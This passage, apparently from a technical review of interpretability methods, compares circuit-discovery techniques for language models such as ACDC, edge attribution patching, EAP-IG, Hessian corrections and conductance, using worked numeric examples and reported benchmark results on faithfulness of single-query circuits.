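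The best-known search method built on activation patching is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the logits, corrupting one edge at a time, and doesn't strictly compute $a_e$ for each edge. If corrupting an edge increases the KL divergence from the original output by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes that edge permanently and tests the next one in the model without it. Whether ACDC keeps an edge therefore depends on which edges it tested earlier. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that merely renumbering the heads within a layer gives a different ACDC circuit of similar quality.

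Wu and Barez timed ACDC on a single IOI query in GPT-2 Large, a mid-sized model. It took about five hours (18,000 seconds) on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, or about 22 milliseconds for each of the model's roughly 811,000 edges. EAP and EAP-IG, which estimate edge effects from gradients, took less than 10 seconds.

### Gradients instead of reruns

Keep the rest of the run fixed and treat L as a function $f$ of the vector that $u$ sends to $v$. Then $f(z_u)$ is the model's ordinary L, $f(z'_u)$ is L after patching, and the indirect effect is the difference between them. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces $f$ with its tangent at $z_u$:

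$$f(z'_u) \approx f(z_u) + (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla f(z_u)$$

Rearranging gives the estimate that researchers call attribution patching:

$$a_e \approx (z_u - z'_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(q)$$

The gradient $\nabla_v L$ describes how L responds to a small change in the total input to $v$. Because $v$ receives only the sum of its inputs, the response doesn't depend on which node the change comes from, so the same gradient can be used for every edge into $v$. A single backward pass, the same procedure used in training, computes these gradients for all nodes. After two forward passes and one backward pass, scoring each edge takes only a multiplication of two vectors.

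As an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, let $u$ output (2, 1) on the Laura sentence and (1, 1) on the Nicholas sentence, and let the gradient at $v$ be (0.4, −3). The outputs differ by (1, 0), so the score is 1 × 0.4 + 0 × (−3) = 0.4. L is far more sensitive to the second coordinate, but that coordinate adds nothing to the score because $u$ outputs the same value there in both runs. For a real prompt, the score is summed over all token positions.

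Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this estimate into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that EAP understates the effect of causally important edges where L is locally flat, because it relies on the gradient at the original input. Suppose L depends on one edge, whose value is 0 on the corrupted query and 1 on the original. L rises steadily from 0 to 3 as the value goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 3. The edge's true effect is 3, but the gradient at the original input is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

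EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs:

$$a_e \approx (z_u - z'_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the original and corrupted queries, the vectors that enter the first layer. At $k = m$ the input is the original query. At smaller $k$ it is a blend of the two, part "Laura" and part "Nicholas", which no text could produce. With $m = 1$ the formula reduces to EAP. In the flat example, the gradients at the five steps are 6, 6, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 2.4, much closer to 3.

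The blended inputs also make it possible to use KL divergence in place of L. At the original input, the divergence compares the model's output with itself, so it is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero. EAP would therefore score every edge at 0.

Hanna and colleagues use 5 steps, and Wu and Barez use 20. Even with 20 steps, finding and testing one circuit for an astronomy question took 9.5 seconds on average. Wu and Barez chose EAP-IG because it had the best average results in the MIB benchmark, where Mueller and colleagues tested it on whole datasets.

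The faster methods may find worse circuits, though the evidence appears to conflict. Syed and colleagues found EAP better than ACDC at recovering the edges of circuits that researchers had worked out by hand for IOI and year completion. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that EAP's circuits perform much worse than ACDC's at the same size. In the three biggest models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size kept 79–99%.

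These results are compatible, because a circuit can contain most of the right parts and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%. A query circuit has to reproduce an answer, so the comparisons that favour ACDC are more relevant. Wu and Barez ruled out ACDC because of its running time, which makes sense for a service that answers many queries a day, but a clinician with one difficult case might well wait five hours.

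### From a list of scores to a circuit

The simplest rule keeps the N edges with the highest scores. Another rule grows the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, along with the node that edge comes from. It stops after N edges. Wu and Barez call the first rule greedy and the second Dijkstra-like, after a classic algorithm for finding shortest paths, but Hanna and colleagues use "greedy" for the second rule.

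One can also keep every edge whose score exceeds a threshold, but this makes the circuit's size hard to control. ACDC's threshold has the same problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, raising or lowering ACDC's threshold by a factor of about 2.5 changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

Growing the circuit from the output ensures that every edge has a path to the output. Top-N selection doesn't, so it can include edges that carry no information to the answer. Neither method ensures that every node has a path from the input. Hanna and colleagues found this problem when testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained so many heads without inputs that pruning the disconnected parts left nothing. The other scoring methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, an edge that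 was essential for high faithfulness.

It is unclear how much the choice between these two rules matters. Hanna and colleagues report that growing from the output gives more faithful circuits than taking the top N. Wu and Barez found similar results from both on three datasets, and they chose top-N because it took less than 0.1 seconds, while growing a circuit of 300,000 edges took 730 seconds. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested both rules to see whether disconnected circuits explained the poor results of EAP-GP, a rival gradient method, but EAP-IG's lead over EAP-GP hardly changed. Disconnection is worth checking for, but it probably isn't the main reason that circuits fail.

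The choice between signed and absolute scores affects which edges end up in the circuit. Suppose that some edges raise L by 4 in total, others lower it by 1, and the effects add up to the model's L of 3. A circuit with all the helpful edges and no harmful ones would have an L of 4, giving an NFS of 1.33 and an NDF of 0.67. Ranking by absolute score can also select the harmful edges. Mueller and colleagues therefore rank by signed score for CPR, which rewards high performance, and by absolute score for CMD, which rewards a match with the model. A query circuit needs to match the model, so absolute scores suit it better in principle.

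Choosing edges by absolute score can let in too many harmful ones. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, proposed filling a fixed share of the budget with the edges that have the highest positive scores, and the rest by absolute score. On validation data for IOI in GPT-2 Small, this cut CMD from 0.041 to 0.022. It made CMD slightly worse for the same task in Gemma-2, and the best share varied by model and task. With a single query, there is no separate validation set for choosing the share.

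They also filtered out edges whose scores had an unstable sign. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, 9.1% of edges with a non-negligible average score were positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. Their filter uses bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the original one with replacement. They drew ten, computed the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of each edge's ten scores, and formed the interval

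$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\, \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

The method keeps an edge only if the whole interval for its score lies on one side of a cut-off. This improved CPR in all six validation comparisons but often made CMD much worse. The method can't measure variation in the scores for a query circuit, because every resample of a one-query dataset is the same query.

Their remaining proposal replaces step-by-step selection with integer linear programming, which finds the best set of edges under explicit constraints. With $x_e$ equal to 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 otherwise, the program solves

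$$\max \sum_{e} a_e\, x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e} x_e \le N$$

and further constraints require every intermediate node to have at least one edge in and one edge out. This method needs only one set of scores, so it could work for a single query, although it scales poorly to large models.

The program achieved much higher total scores than growing the circuit from the output, but its circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. Another possible explanation is that the program maximises a sum, and even a sum of perfectly accurate indirect effects could be a bad guide to what the edges do together. Either way, selecting edges better from the same scores seems unlikely to improve faithfulness much.

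### Near-ties at the cut-off

Any rule that limits the number of edges may keep one edge and leave out another with almost the same score. If information reaches the logits through an unbranched chain of edges, corrupting any one of them blocks the same information, so their exact indirect effects are equal and their ranking depends only on estimation error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 3 on the original query and 0 on the corrupted one. Information reaches the logits by three routes: directly from the input, through head A, and through head C. These contribute 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8 respectively. The budget is three edges.

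| Edge | Exact effect | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| input to logits | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| input to A | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A to logits | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| input to C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| C to logits | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Under estimate 1, the top three edges are the direct edge and the edges into A and C. The circuit includes neither head's edge to the logits, so its L is 1.4 and its NFS is 0.47. Under estimate 2, the top three include the whole route through A, and the NFS rises to 0.73. No score differs by more than 0.02 between the two estimates. Growing the circuit from the logits would find the route through A in both cases, but only because A's edge to the logits happens to score higher than C's, by 0.01 in the first estimate and 0.03 in the second.

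Real searches are sensitive in a similar way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that EAP finds structurally different circuits when only the names in IOI prompts change. For graphs built from a single prompt with a replacement model, *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes a way to find the edges that don't depend on the cut-off. It prunes the same graph under many settings and gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of settings in which it survives. Stability scores would flag the borderline edges in the table, but they wouldn't correct an edge score that is badly wrong at every setting.

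### How single-query circuits perform

Wu and Barez compared query and capability circuits on IOI in GPT-2 Small, giving each circuit 1,000 edges, or 3.1% of the model's edges. The query circuits recovered less than 50% of the model's performance per query on average, while the capability circuit recovered roughly 65% on the dataset. One would expect the query circuits to do better, since each only has to explain the one prompt that produced it.

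But these percentages may not be comparable, since Wu and Barez define the capability figure as one ratio for the whole dataset and the query figure as an average over queries. Write $g_i$ for the gap between the model's L on query $i$ and on its corrupted version. If performance over the dataset is the total or average of L, then

$$\text{NFS}(D) = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, \text{NFS}_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

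so queries with large gaps count for more. Take two queries with gaps of 5 and 1, of which a circuit recovers 70% and 20%. The average per query is 45%, but the dataset figure is 3.7/6, or 62%. In this example, the way of averaging alone produces a difference as large as the one Wu and Barez report.

Whether it does so on IOI is hard to predict. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that circuits tended to score worse on sentences with small gaps, which would make the dataset figure higher. But Miller and colleagues got higher percentages for the hand-found IOI circuit by averaging over prompts. A fair test would run the capability circuit on each query and average its scores in the same way. Until someone does this, the 15-point difference is weak evidence that query circuits are worse than capability circuits. Still, less than 50% is a poor result for one of the easiest tasks in the field.

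Results on exam questions are much worse. On the 152 astronomy questions in MMLU, Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct needed about 100,000 edges, 25.9% of the model, to beat edges chosen at random. Taking more integration steps didn't help. Across MMLU, reaching an average NDF of 0.6 took about 200,000 edges, more than half the model, which is too many for anyone to read the circuit as an explanation.

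EAP-IG's scores could contain a good deal of information about which edges matter, even though the circuits built from them do no better than random ones. A small random circuit is unlikely to contain an unbroken route from the question to the answer, so it may leave L close to its corrupted value. A small EAP-IG circuit may move L a long way but overshoot, as happened on the first marketing question, so its NDF is 0.

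Wu and Barez offer two possible explanations for the astronomy result. Answering a natural question may take a large part of the network, or there may be a small faithful circuit that EAP-IG misses. Finding one small circuit that reproduces the answer would confirm the second explanation for that question, unless the match is a coincidence, but failing to find one would not confirm the first, because nobody can check all the candidates. Wu and Barez favour the second explanation because their search over paraphrases found much smaller circuits with high scores. The correct explanation may also differ between questions, which can't be seen in an average over 152 of them.

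### Wu and Barez's diagnosis

The explanation of the failure combines several independent claims. One is that gradients from a single input are noisy. An edge that carries features irrelevant to the answer can still have a non-zero gradient, and therefore a non-zero score. This would be an estimation error, so activation patching should remove it by measuring the edge's effect directly.

Exact measurement would not help with their next claim, that indirect effects leave out combinations of edges. For two edges $i$ and $j$,

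$$a_{i \cup j} \ne a_i + a_j$$

in general, where the left side is the fall in L when both edges carry corrupted values in the same run. An edge may have a large effect in the intact model but contribute little inside a circuit that lacks the edges it works with. A ranking of single edges has no way to represent this.

Neither claim explains why query circuits should do worse than capability circuits, which use the same kind of scores. Wu and Barez attribute the difference to averaging. An edge that scores 5 on one prompt and 0 on 999 others may rank first in a circuit for that one prompt, but its average score is 0.005, so it ranks far lower for a capability circuit.

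This argument holds only if such occasional high scores are mostly errors. If the edge does matter for that one prompt, a query circuit should include it, and averaging would wrongly remove it. This may have happened in one of Wu and Barez's own experiments. When they averaged the scores from a query and its paraphrases, the circuits were no better than those from the query alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may have lowered the scores of edges that were crucial only to the original wording.

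## Errors in gradient estimates of an edge's effect

Wu and Barez's first explanation for the poor results of query circuits is gradient noise, meaning that an edge's score can differ from its true indirect effect. The word "noise" is slightly misleading because these errors aren't random. EAP and EAP-IG each produce the same scores every time they are run on the Amy prompt. If the errors are large enough to change which edges rank in the top 1,000, better estimates should produce better circuits.

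Most research on such errors concerns attention heads and MLP neurons (individual units in an MLP block), with only a few tests on edges. The same mathematics applies to all three, because each carries a vector or number that the researcher replaces with its corrupted value.

### Where the straight line goes wrong

Suppose that L depends on a single number $a$ as $L = a^2$, and that $a$ is 1 on the original query and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching takes L from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The slope of $a^2$ at 1 is 2, so the gradient estimate of the change is 2 × (−1) = −2, which is twice the true change. (These figures are changes in L, so a helpful edge has a negative value. The edge score is the same number with the opposite sign.)

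The estimate is wrong because the function is not linear in $a$. The next term in the Taylor expansion accounts for the curvature. It is half the second derivative times the square of the change in $a$, or ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1. Adding it to −2 gives the exact answer, −1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply the same expansion to a component of a language model. Let $a$ be the component's activation, $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it, and $M$ the function that gives L for each value of $a$. The true change is $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$, the gradient estimate is $\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$, and the error is

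$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at the original activation, and $\Phi$ contains the higher-order terms. If $H$ changes at a rate of at most $c$ between $a$ and $a + \delta$, then $|\Phi|$ is at most $c\,\|\delta\|^3 / 6$. For small patches, the Hessian term therefore makes up nearly all the error.

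Dividing that term by the estimate gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

For $a^2$ the score is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, and the actual error is half the size of the estimate. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound. A score near 1 means that curvature could cancel the estimate or reverse its sign. Researchers can compute the score without patching anything, so they can use it to spot components whose estimates may be unreliable before measuring their effects.

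Computing the full matrix $H$ would take a lot of computation, but the score and the correction need only its product with $\delta$. A first backward pass computes the gradient $g$. A second differentiates the number $g \cdot \delta$ to get the vector $H\delta$, and the correction uses the dot product of that vector with $\delta$. Zhang and Wang call this the Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, it took 2.8 times as long as the plain gradient estimate.

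The correction doesn't help with a saturated function, such as the earlier example in which L rises to 3 and then stays flat. At the original value of 1, the slope and second derivative are both zero, so the estimate is 0 with or without the correction, although the true change is −3.

For such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. In the flat example, five steps give an estimate of −2.4, the same size as EAP-IG's. The sharp corner in this example violates their assumption that $H$ changes gradually. Where the assumption holds, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K, so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter.

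### Curvature from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang tested whether the gradient estimate of an MLP neuron's effect can be corrected using only the known second derivative of the neuron's activation function. In three model families, these corrections left errors above 750%, far larger than the errors without correction. The second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of the relevant curvature arises in the later attention heads, MLP blocks and rescaling steps that the neuron's output passes through.

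On IOI, the gradient estimate greatly understates the effect of one head in GPT-2 Small, L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero). The head's true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but its gradient estimate is only 0.174, which ranks 27th. The HVP correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so a circuit of 20 heads would now include it, though the estimate is still only about half the true effect. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang suggest a correction. They describe L4H11 as a detector of repeated tokens, while the original IOI study listed it among the heads that attend to the previous token. On either account, its signal passes through several later heads before it affects the choice of name.

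For a broader comparison, Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest true effects in each model and task. They expressed the average error on those heads as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient only | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
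| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error. Patching changes the activations so much that a curve fitted at the original value no longer describes the function at the corrupted one, so the correction overshoots. Using five steps reduces the error, but only to slightly below that of the plain gradient.

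The errors on the factual questions are harder to explain, because smaller steps reduce them less than they should if curvature were the only cause. Five steps reduce the error only from 52% to 41% in Gemma-2-2B, and integrating the gradient over ten steps, with only the head in question changing, gives almost the same figure. On IOI in Pythia-410M, this integration has an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, although in theory it converges on the exact effect. The function may change too abruptly for any of these step sizes, or the estimates and the reference measurements may differ in some detail of the intervention. The corruption may also contribute, since Zhang and Wang replaced one token in the factual questions with a random word from the vocabulary. Factual recall, where the errors are large, is closer than IOI to what an exam question requires.

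These errors are for the most important heads, and the typical estimate is much better. Across all heads, the plain gradient's median relative error was between 4% and 7% in the four models with reported figures. For neurons measured before their activation function, it was about 33–35%. Correction barely changed the ranking of heads, so a correction like this matters mainly for near-ties at the cut-off. On GPT-2 IOI, the plain gradient found 19 of the top 20 heads, and the corrected version found all 20.

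The reliability score is useful but gives many false alarms. With a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, it flagged 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had an error that large.

Zhang and Wang also applied the correction to edges and tested the resulting circuits on the MIB benchmark. The five-step version beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of the six model-task combinations. Compared with EAP-IG, it lowered CMD from 0.032 to 0.025 on IOI in GPT-2 Small and from 0.070 to 0.027 on simple multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where plain EAP had the lowest CMD.

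This is the best evidence that estimation error affects circuits as well as rankings, and it suggests that more accurate scores for single edges can help. But these are capability circuits, and CMD gives little weight to small circuits. It is an open question whether the same correction would fix a 1,000-edge circuit for the Amy prompt.

### A few exact measurements

The HVP correction is cheap only when one calculation covers all the components together. Zhang and Wang then assign each component its share of the product. For component $i$, the share is

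$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The correction for that component alone is the term with $j = i$, and the other terms come from its interactions with everything else. Isolating the $j = i$ term exactly takes separate forward and backward passes for each component, whereas activation patching gives the component's true effect with only one forward pass. Zhang and Wang used isolated scores for their edge-level circuits, so those results show the value of accurate scores more than an efficient way to compute them.

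It may therefore make more sense to measure some effects exactly and use the errors in their gradient estimates to correct the other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) proposes such a method, called Guided-AP. It can work from a single prompt, as finding a query circuit requires. It relies on the observation that, on one prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign.

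1. Estimate every component's effect from one gradient calculation.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw a small sample evenly from the groups.
3. Measure the sampled effects with activation patching and take the median error.
4. Add that median to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on measuring the components with the largest estimates.

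The main comparison is between Guided-AP and a method that uses the same computing time only to measure the effects with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on IOI, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B.

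The sample has to represent ordinary components. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest components instead, the average error on IOI in Gemma was nearly twice what it was with no shift. The errors in large estimates are unusual, so they are a poor guide to the errors in the thousands of small estimates.

A 26% reduction in error helps less with building circuits than the figure suggests. The remaining error was only about 1% of the total effect on the three Gemma tasks, and the simpler method already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate also leaves their signed order unchanged. For example, if three edges have estimated scores of 0.10, 0.04 and −0.06 and the median error is 0.03, the corrected scores are 0.13, 0.07 and −0.03. Ranking by signed score gives the same order as before, but ranking by absolute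 size swaps the second and third edges. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate individual effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

They ran their single-prompt experiments on neurons and their experiments across prompts on heads, so the method's value for edges is unknown. Testing it would be easy, because 256 exact measurements would take about six seconds at the 22 milliseconds per edge that ACDC took in GPT-2 Large.

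Their work across prompts is also relevant to Wu and Barez's claim about noise. In a GPT-2 example, a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another, and four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On factual completion in two larger models, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75–79%. The pattern doesn't always hold, and on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B the same procedure raised the error by 52%.

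Averaging over a dataset doesn't remove errors that recur across prompts. The estimate for L4H11 was an average over 50 prompts and was still less than a quarter of the true effect. Such an error would affect a capability circuit as well as a query circuit. Estimation error can therefore explain why query circuits do worse than capability circuits only to the extent that it varies from prompt to prompt, and the evidence suggests that a good part of it doesn't vary.

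### Changing the backward pass

Another approach keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules for calculating it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The score has the same form as attribution patching:

$$(z' - z)^\top \rho$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the component's outputs on the original and corrupted queries. The coefficient $\rho$ replaces the gradient, and the score estimates the change in $L$, as in attribution patching.

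To compute $\rho$, the method treats some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. For example, it holds fixed the factor that rescales a node's input. Where the network multiplies two signals that depend on the same input, the method halves the gradient to avoid counting the effect twice. For $L = a^2$, which is $a$ times $a$, this reduces the slope at $a = 1$ from 2 to 1. The estimate for a patch from 1 to 0 is then −1, the exact change in $L$.

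The agreement depends on the patch ending at zero. For a patch from 1 to 0.5, the true change is −0.75, the ordinary gradient gives −1, and the halved gradient gives −0.5. The rules replace one approximation with another that often happens to suit transformers better, but unlike the HVP correction, they don't measure the curvature.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. With only a few dozen MLP blocks, one very bad estimate can bring the correlation close to zero even if the other estimates are useful. In GPT-2 Small, the estimate for the first MLP block is particularly bad. The gains from RelP were smaller for attention outputs.

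RelP scores nodes and, in a separate test, sparse features, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the model. Extending it to edges would raise a problem with attention. One of RelP's rules holds the attention weights constant, so no credit passes back through the query and key channels, which determine where a head attends, and every edge into those channels would score zero. An IOI circuit needs such edges because the model finds the answer partly by turning attention away from the repeated name.

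### Conductance and integrated gradients

CEAP, the scoring rule that Wu and colleagues used in their study of sample 78, does apply to edges. It modifies EAP-IG and needs the same kind of blended inputs. Let $a^k$ be one coordinate of the edge's value at step $k$ of $K$ on the way from the corrupted query to the original, and let $g^k$ be the gradient of L with respect to that coordinate. The two scores are

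$$\text{integrated gradients} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\, \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}$$

$$\text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

and both add up over the coordinates. (Because the path now ends at the original query, a positive score again means a helpful edge.) Integrated gradients give every step the same weight, as if the edge's value moved at a steady pace. Conductance weights each gradient by how far the value actually moved during that step.

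The difference can reverse a ranking. Let $t$ run from 0 at the corrupted query to 1 at the original, and suppose L is the sum of two separate contributions. The first edge has the value $a = t^2$ and contributes $a^2$. The second has the value $b = t$ and contributes $0.8b$. Corrupting the first edge alone lowers L by 1, and corrupting the second alone lowers it by 0.8, so the first matters more. With very many steps, the integrated-gradients score of the first edge becomes

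$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 2t^2\, dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

while the second edge scores 0.8 and ranks higher. The first edge's value changes fastest near the end of the path, where its gradient is also highest, and equal weights miss this. Its conductance is

$$\int_0^1 2t^2 \cdot 2t\, dt = 1$$

which is its true effect.

Wu and colleagues prove the general result, which they call additive order preservation. If L is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the absolute size of their isolated effects, because adding up gradient times movement along a branch's own path gives exactly the change in that branch's contribution. Integrated gradients may rank them differently.

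In a real transformer, edges feed into shared nodes that combine them nonlinearly, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Wu and colleagues argue that it is still informative because the first-order Taylor expansion of any function is a sum of branches. That is true, but their argument relies on the first-order approximation, which fails when curvature is large.

In their experiments, CEAP's theoretical advantage led to more consistent circuits but not to more faithful ones. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset, found a circuit from each, and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. With 200 steps for each method, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as unfaithful. The test measures variation between samples of a dataset, so it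 is only weak evidence of whether CEAP would find a better circuit for one query.

### Why 1,000 integration steps did not help

Wu and Barez tried to improve EAP-IG on the astronomy questions by increasing the number of steps from 5 to as many as 1,000. The circuits were no better, even though finding and testing a single one took about four minutes at 1,000 steps. They consider this consistent with their diagnosis of noisy gradients and interactions between edges, which they say refining single-edge effects cannot resolve.

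The result does rule out one explanation. If 20 steps had been too few to approximate the integral, 1,000 should have helped.

But the integral differs from an edge's indirect effect because EAP-IG moves every activation in the model from its corrupted to its original value at the same time, whereas activation patching changes a single edge. Zhang and Wang emphasize this difference when explaining why they integrated over one head at a time in their own comparisons.

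Suppose $L = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values on two edges, both 1 on the original query and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting $a$ alone takes $L$ from 1 to 0, so its indirect effect is 1. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages 0.5 as both values rise together from 0 to 1. EAP-IG's score for $a$ therefore approaches 0.5 as the number of steps grows. The score of ⅔ for the edge with value $t^2$ is a similar error, even though the two contributions in that example add up.

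EAP-IG with 1,000 steps can therefore precisely calculate a quantity that differs from an edge's actual effect. The poor circuits could result from badly estimated effects, from accurately estimated effects that poorly predict what edges do together, or from both. Wu and Barez's experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so by itself it doesn't show that interactions between edges are the cause.

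Zhang and Wang's results also suggest that accurate estimates of individual effects may not be enough for choosing a circuit's edges. They tested how well GIM, a method designed to find faithful circuits by modifying gradients, estimated the isolated effects of heads. It was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They conclude that estimating one component's effect and choosing edges for a circuit are distinct objectives, and that a method can suit one but not the other.

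A direct test would measure every edge's effect on one query by activation patching, build a circuit from the exact scores, and compare it with an EAP-IG circuit of the same size. In GPT-2 Small this would take about 12 minutes per query, even at the speed ACDC reached in the larger GPT-2 Large. If the exact scores produced much more faithful circuits, estimation error would be the main problem. If they did no better, the problem would be ranking edges by their separate effects. ACDC's better circuits don't show which explanation is right, because ACDC removes edges cumulatively, which partly accounts for how edges work together.

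## Edges whose effects depend on one another

Wu and Barez's other explanation for the poor results of query circuits is that the effects of edges depend on one another. If they are right, even exact scores for every edge on the Amy prompt could lead to a bad circuit.

### Three networks with two edges

In each of these invented networks, L depends on two edges. Their values, $a$ and $b$, are 1 on the original query and 0 on the corrupted one.

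| Network | L | Effect of $a$ alone | Effect of $b$ alone | Sum | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $a + b - ab$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Cancelling | $5a - 3b$ | 5 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction between two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects.

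In the OR network, either edge alone keeps L at 1. Corrupting one doesn't change L while the other is intact, so both score 0 and rank below any edge with the slightest effect. A circuit that drops both has an L of 0, although keeping either one would have reproduced the answer perfectly.

In the AND network, corrupting either $a$ or $b$ reduces L to 0, so each edge's score is the whole effect, 1. Counting the effect twice can lead to choosing these edges over better ones. Suppose two independent edges also add 0.9 each to L, for a total of 2.8, and the budget is two edges. Edges $a$ and $b$ score highest, but together they recover only 1, for an NFS of 0.36. The two independent edges would have recovered 1.8, for an NFS of 0.64.

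The edges in the cancelling network don't interact, and their scores are exactly right. But a circuit with only the first edge has an L of 5, while the full model's L is 2, which gives the circuit an NFS of 2.5 and an NDF of 0. Effects on faithfulness aren't additive even when effects on L are, because faithfulness depends on the distance between the circuit's L and the model's.

Choosing edges by their joint faithfulness would avoid that mistake but could introduce another. If the cancelling network gains two edges with effects of 1.8 and −1.8, the model's L stays at 2. The best one-edge circuit is now the 1.8 edge, with an NDF of 0.9, even though the edges with effects of 5 and −3 each affect L more. A search that tests whole sets can find such accidental matches more easily than a ranking can.

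### The terms that separate scores omit

Let $\delta_i$ be the corrupted value of edge $i$ minus its original value, and let $H_{ij}$ contain the mixed second derivatives of L with respect to edges $i$ and $j$. For a set $S$ of edges that don't feed into one another, the joint effect is, to second order,

$$a_S \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i \;-\; \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

Each $a_i$ already includes the curvature along its own edge. The second sum contains the cross-terms, which no separate score includes. In the AND network, the mixed derivative is 1 and both changes are −1, so the cross-term is 1 and the joint effect is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the OR network, the mixed derivative is −1, so the joint effect is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Zhang and Wang leave the cross-terms out of their correction because these terms don't affect the ranking of single components, but they acknowledge that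 the terms affect scores for whole circuits.

Edges in series interact even without curvature. If one edge carries a signal into a head and another carries it out, corrupting the outgoing edge overwrites the incoming edge's contribution. Each edge's score then equals the full effect of the signal, as in the AND network.

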